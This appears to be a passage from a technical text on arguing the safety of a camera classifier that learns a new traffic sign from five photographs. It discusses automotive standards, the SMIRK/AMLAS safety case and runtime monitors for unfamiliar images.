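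ISO 21448 covers this situation as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Abrecht and colleagues describe its model of cause and effect, which fits our camera well. Rain at night is the triggering condition. It exposes a weakness in the classifier, whose prototype comes from daylight photographs. The classifier then wrongly outputs "deer", and the car may drive too fast for the hazard ahead. The developer has to look for such triggering conditions, test the known ones and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. After release, the developer has to monitor the vehicles in case the risk estimate was wrong or the world changes. The standard does not define acceptable risk. Its formula for test drives, for example, requires the developer to supply a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour.

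ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is mainly about machine learning. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, and covers wrong outputs, systematic errors and hardware errors of AI elements. It sets out a separate life cycle for datasets, in which the developer analyses how the data could cause harm, writes requirements for the dataset, then designs, collects, verifies, validates and maintains it. For our sign, the analysis would show that all five photographs were taken in daylight. One clause deals with the role of quantitative targets and another with the design of metrics and thresholds, which suggests that developers derive the numbers for their own systems. The document doesn't cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail, so it probably has no rule for few-shot learning. ISO marked it for revision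 in February 2026, so it may change soon.

UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case itself. It applies to products that operate without human supervision, so it fits a self-driving car better than a driver assistance system. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including training data and changes in the ODD, and requires an independent assessment. The maker must also define indicators that would reveal after release that a claim no longer holds. For our camera, one indicator could be the share of the new sign's known locations where passing cars report it.

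| Standard | Main subject | Data and shift | Number for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and software | No specific treatment of training data | None; its failure rates are for hardware |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | Search for triggering conditions, monitoring after release | None; the developer sets the acceptable risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning in vehicles | Dataset life cycle | Apparently left to the developer |
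| UL 4600 | The safety case | Topics the argument must cover | None; the developer justifies its own |

A maker can't look up how many images a class needs or how far accuracy is allowed to fall at night, so it has to choose these numbers and defend them.

Catalogues of known weaknesses help prevent omissions in the safety case. Abrecht and colleagues list 14 "safety concerns" of deep networks in four groups: the open world, the data, the network itself, and its evaluation. They organise the list by cause because different causes can lead to the same wrong output but need different remedies. Our camera could read the new sign as a deer because it has no night photographs, because compression removed fine detail, or because the authority changed the pictogram after the photographs were taken. More night photographs would help only with the first.

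They also point out that ordinary training gives every image the same weight, while risk depends on how often a situation occurs and how much harm it can do. If the new sign makes up 1% of warning signs and is missed at the same rate as the others, but missing it is 100 times as harmful, it contributes about as much risk as all the others together. A list of concerns doesn't establish when the maker has done enough about each one, which Willers and colleagues called an open question in an earlier catalogue.

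### A complete safety case for a small problem

For *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a pedestrian emergency braking system and published its code, data and safety case. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, another network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and rules exclude implausible results such as pedestrians in mid-air. The car brakes, always at full power, only if the detection passes both checks.

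They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and which of the car's safety requirements it must meet.
2. Turn those into requirements for the model.
3. Specify and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Test it inside the complete system.

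Each stage produces an argument in which evidence supports claims, and the whole method calls for 34 documents.

SMIRK has two hazards. It can miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. It can also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which is severe and which the driver cannot counteract. Our camera can make the same two kinds of error, missing a new sign or reporting one that isn't there, and their severity depends on what the car does with the reading.

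The ODD is as simple as the team could make it. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. The sensors are clean.

The team wrote 20 data requirements under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The images had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from all angles, at speeds up to 15 km/h and partly out of view. The boxes around them could be at most 10% larger than necessary. The team ran 616 scenarios with each of the simulator's eight human figures, plus 100 with simple shapes such as cones, which must not trigger braking.

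No human figure appeared in more than one dataset, which follows the same principle as keeping each physical sign on one side of the split. Developers trained the network on three figures and tested it on two others. Engineers from a firm that had taken no part in the training verified it on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. They reported results for all the data and for eight slices: near, far, running, walking, partly hidden, male, female and child. They included no slice for darkness or rain because the ODD excludes both.

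The verification data had 208,884 images, and these were the main results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

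Without the check, the detector produced too many false detections. With it, SMIRK met all the limits in the table, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the component is safe enough for its ODD. However, their written requirements set the limit for five-frame sequences at 1%, not the 3% given in their results. At 2.3%, the complete system fails the requirement as written.

The team then tested the whole system in the simulator. Testing every combination of conditions would have taken 2,430 pedestrian scenarios, so the team chose 25 that together covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. Even if the 25 scenarios had been independent draws from real driving, braking in all of them would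 be compatible with failing to brake 11% of the time, and they weren't random draws because the team chose them for coverage.

### When the check rejects a person

The check for unfamiliar images uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. The team first gave it the whole camera image. This showed promise for large changes, such as nightfall or heavy fog, but the background hid the difference between a pedestrian and a cone. The team then gave it only the contents of the detector's box, which worked better. The results were still so unreliable within ten metres that SMIRK skips the check at that range.

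The check rejected every simple shape in the verification data, but it also rejected people. Within 50 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional images, 2,546 came from the slice for male pedestrians, which in this dataset contained only the construction worker. The detector had recognised him, but the check then rejected him as unfamiliar.

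None of the three figures in the verification data had appeared in training, yet the check rarely rejected the businesswoman or the child. Perhaps it rejected the third figure more often because he wore work clothes, while the training figures all wore casual or business clothes. The dataset had 200,000 images but only three new people, and verifying a requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance takes many more.

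SMIRK doesn't brake for an object it has rejected as unfamiliar, and one rejection lasts for the rest of the encounter. This makes sense as a way to prevent ghost braking but is dangerous if the object is a person. Depending on how the car responds, a monitor can therefore make a system less safe even when it correctly identifies something as unfamiliar.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The simulated scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds and contain only objects that someone added, so the detector had few chances to mistake an ordinary object for a person. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. The safety case treats SMIRK as the only assistance system in the car, and the team warns against using it in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

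### What five photographs leave out

The maker of our camera can complete the first two AMLAS stages without more images. It can define what the car does with the new sign and require the camera to read the sign from, say, 25 metres on a wet night.

The argument first fails at the data stage. AMLAS calls for separate development, test and verification data, which five daylight photographs can't provide. The data requirements would be incomplete for any ODD that includes darkness, and most slices of the test would be empty.

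Verification has the same problem. The maker needs 42 independent images without an error to show with 95% confidence that the camera misses no more than 7% of new signs, the limit SMIRK used for pedestrians. Showing this in each of the 144 test cells takes 6,048 images. Deployment testing is easier, since the maker can drive the complete car past printed plates.

Stand-in signs provide some of the missing evidence, but they test the learning procedure, whereas SMIRK's evidence comes from testing the specific trained model its safety case covers. AMLAS can accommodate stand-ins if the maker splits the verification claim into one about the procedure and one about how closely the new sign resembles the old ones. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker because there is only one new sign.

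### Monitors for unfamiliar images

Developers usually deal with conditions outside the tested range by adding a runtime monitor, as SMIRK's did. A monitor can raise a false alarm on an image that the vision component could have handled, or miss one that it couldn't.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, used large pretrained networks as monitors. For each network, a statistical model learns which feature vectors are common among the training images. The monitor then flags any new image whose vector is too unlike those. The simplest version compares the vector with the average training vector. The most successful version uses a normalising flow, a network that learns to transform the training vectors into a bell-shaped distribution, in which unusual images end up far from the centre.

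The table shows the share of shifted images that the monitor missed when its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of familiar images. The monitor uses a normalising flow in every row. The training images came mostly from German cities, and the obstacles are real objects lying on the road.

| Network | Obstacles | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, larger encoder (Swin-B) | 16% | 8% | 2% | 35% | 4% |
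| Grounding DINO, smaller encoder (Swin-T) | 16% | 13% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| CLIP, largest ResNet | 37% | 4% | 23% | 22% | 3% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 46% | 46% | 31% | 58% | 28% |

The best monitor found nearly all night images but missed a third of the rainy ones. It missed almost none of the images with artificial drops on the lens, so a maker that tested only with artificial rain would have overestimated it. Its performance also depends heavily on the network it uses. With a CLIP network of about the same design as the monitored one, it missed roughly half the images with heavy artificial fog, while GradNorm, an older method that uses the monitored network's own gradients, missed only 6%.

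A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame can be a problem in a car. The camera in the earlier timing example has about 11 frames to read a sign at night. If false alarms in different frames were independent, the monitor would flag 43% of familiar signs in at least one frame. Under SMIRK's rule that one rejection is final, the camera would ignore all of those signs. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the actual share would be lower, but the maker has to measure it over whole encounters rather than single frames.

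Keser and colleagues also tested whether the network makes more errors on flagged images. They ran a network trained on German streets on images of Indian ones and kept only the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The average overlap between predicted and labelled areas rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The monitor did filter out images with more errors, but the network still did poorly on those that were kept. At the usual threshold, the monitor would have flagged nearly every Indian image, leaving the car with almost no usable output there.

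These networks are too big for the smallest processors. Swin-B has about 88 million parameters and Swin-T about 28 million, compared with MCUNet's 0.46 million. At 32 bits per parameter, Swin-T needs roughly 110 megabytes for its weights, a little less than the smallest street-scene network in the first section needs. Swin-T might fit on the car's central computer, which could check a few images per second while the camera reads the signs.

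### Monitoring with less computation

SafeML II, which Aslansefat and colleagues developed and tried on traffic signs, collects feature values from recent images for each class and checks whether their distribution differs from that in training. One measure of the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If 10% of training images but 70% of recent images have a feature value below 2, the gap at 2 is 60 percentage points, and the distance is the largest such gap at any value. If the distributions differ greatly, the system can collect more images or ask a person to decide.

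The arithmetic is simple enough for a small chip, but the method needs a group of images, and our camera passes one sign at a time. The method could compare the 11 frames of one encounter with the five photographs. With so few images, the distributions would have to differ by roughly 70 percentage points for the result to be significant at the 5% level, even if the frames were independent. The method is better suited to a maker that collects readings from the whole fleet to check whether this month's new signs look different from last month's.

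*Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares each new image with a limited number of typical training images, called memories, which are selected by clustering. The monitor compares the images by brightness, contrast and structure. It then uses conformal prediction to turn the distance into a p-value, which is low if few familiar images are as far from the memories. In one example, an emergency braking system trained only on cars in front of it crashed into a cyclist. The monitor flagged the cyclist and marked the unfamiliar part of the image, which helps an engineer see what the training data lacks.

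Because successive frames are related, Yang and colleagues combine their p-values with a harmonic mean, which doesn't require independence. For three frames with p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.01}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{0.5}}\approx 0.029$$

One very unusual frame can therefore raise the alarm for the whole sequence.

The method needs no large network. A hundred memories of 128 by 128 pixels take up about 5 megabytes, although comparing every frame with all of them takes time. The method also guarantees a limit on false alarms, provided that the familiar images it receives in service are like the calibration images. The guarantee does not cover misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so the maker still has to test whether this one detects rain.

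### Evidence for the monitor

A monitor for our sign also needs reference images. If the maker uses its whole archive, the monitor will treat rainy nights as familiar because the archive has many images of old signs in those conditions. It would then accept rainy-night images of the new sign, even though nobody has tested the new sign in those conditions. If the maker uses only the five photographs, the monitor may flag every night image, which would prevent the camera from ever using the new class after dark. A conformal monitor limited to 5% false alarms also needs at least 19 calibration images before it can flag anything, so five are too few.

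The best solution is probably to use both the archive and a simple list of the conditions in which the maker has tested each sign. The archive can show whether the scene as a whole is unusual. If the list for the new sign includes only dry daylight, the car can use its light and rain sensors to detect other conditions and treat the reading as unreliable, without needing a network to judge whether a wet pictogram looks unusual.

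The maker also has to test any added monitor under shift, since it can fail in the same conditions as the camera. Suppose the camera misreads 80% of new signs on a wet night and the monitor misses 35% of images in those conditions. If the two errors are independent, 28% of encounters end in a misreading without an alarm. The figure could be as high as 35% if the monitor tends to miss the same images that the camera misreads, or as low as 15% if it mostly misses images that the camera reads correctly. The separate error rates don't show which is true, so the maker has to run both on the same images and count the misreadings that raise no alarm.

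No test can include every shift that might occur. Keser and colleagues' results for fog, night and snow are encouraging, but someone had to think of those conditions and collect images of them. For a condition nobody has thought of, both the monitor's miss rate and the camera's error rate are unknown. A general monitor can still be worth having, because a maker can test it with millions of existing images and use it for every sign.

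### The argument for the new sign

If the maker keeps the backbone frozen and adds one prototype, a safety case for the new sign could consist of the following claims.

| Claim | Available evidence | Assumption | Gap | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera still reads old signs | Archive images, before and after the update | The archive resembles the road | Conditions missing from the archive | More data before release |
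| It reads the new sign in dry daylight | Tests with printed plates | Printed plates look like real ones | Dirt, ageing and real surroundings | More data before release |
| It reads the new sign on a wet night | Old signs as stand-ins, plates on a closed road | Rain and darkness affect the new pictogram no more than the old ones | No images of real plates in these conditions | Narrower domain, map data |
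| It works with each camera and chip | Tests of the compressed network on each | Cars on sale match the test units | Cameras introduced later | Narrower domain: tested hardware only |
| The car recognises untested conditions | Light and rain sensors, tests of the monitor | New shifts resemble tested ones | Misreadings without an alarm | Driver warning |
| A misreading doesn't cause harm | Tests of the whole car with the hazard present | Another sensor detects the hazard in time | Hazards that no sensor detects | Second sensor, lower speed |

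The claim about old signs has the strongest evidence, because the maker can repeat the test on its entire archive. The evidence is weakest for wet nights, where the stand-ins in the earlier example supported only an upper limit of 12% misreadings. That may be acceptable if the car only shows the sign on the dashboard, but it is not enough for a self-driving car that relies on the reading to choose its speed.

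The maker could narrow the domain so that the new class is used only in dry daylight. The safety case then needs no claim about wet nights, but the car will still pass the sign in those conditions. If the driver is responsible, the camera can report nothing and leave the driver to read the sign. A self-driving car has no driver to do this, so it needs a safe response to a sign it can't identify, such as slowing down for any unidentified warning triangle. This response depends on detecting the triangle, for which the maker has thousands of training images, rather than the pictogram, for which it has five. It works only if the classifier outputs no class for the sign, and it makes the car slow down unnecessarily in some places.

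Map data can give the car the locations of the new signs, as long as the authority publishes them and the maker keeps the map current. A second sensor helps with only some hazards. Radar can detect an animal on the road, but it can't read a pictogram, and it may not detect ice or a sharp bend. A driver warning works only if the driver is paying attention, and too many false warnings will lead the driver to ignore them.

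Collecting more data is often the simplest remedy, if the maker can photograph printed plates on a few wet nights before the rule takes effect. If not, the maker can release the daylight version and extend the domain later.

### Whether restrictions solve the problem

One view is that restrictions like these make a few-shot component acceptable. No perception system works everywhere, and engineers routinely build safe systems from imperfect parts. SMIRK's safety case depends on a very narrow ODD, and its developers could never have completed it for all roads and weather. Combining weak sources can also work much better than using any one of them alone. If the camera misses 12% of new signs at night, the map lacks 5% of them, and these errors are independent, both sources miss only 0.6% of the signs.

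The opposing view is that restrictions only change what the maker has to prove. Instead of showing that the camera can read the sign in rain, the maker has to show that the car recognises rain, that the map is current and that the driver responds to warnings. These claims can fail too, sometimes for the same reason as the camera. In the month after the new sign appears, the camera has learned from only five photographs and the map may lack half of the new locations. The car then has no correct information for 6% of the signs, ten times as many as before. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images was a safety measure, but it caused most of the missed pedestrians within 50 metres.

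Restrictions move the burden of proof to a new claim, which can be useful if that claim is easier to prove. A maker can test a rain sensor on thousands of wet and dry drives without images of the new sign. It can check whether a map is current by comparing it with the authority's records, and use old signs to test the response to unidentified triangles. But testing whether a monitor will recognise exactly those images in which the camera misreads the new pictogram requires the night images that the maker lacks. For our camera, the maker should therefore prefer restrictions that it can verify without the new sign, and keep the new class switched off in any condition where the safety argument still depends on images the maker doesn't have.
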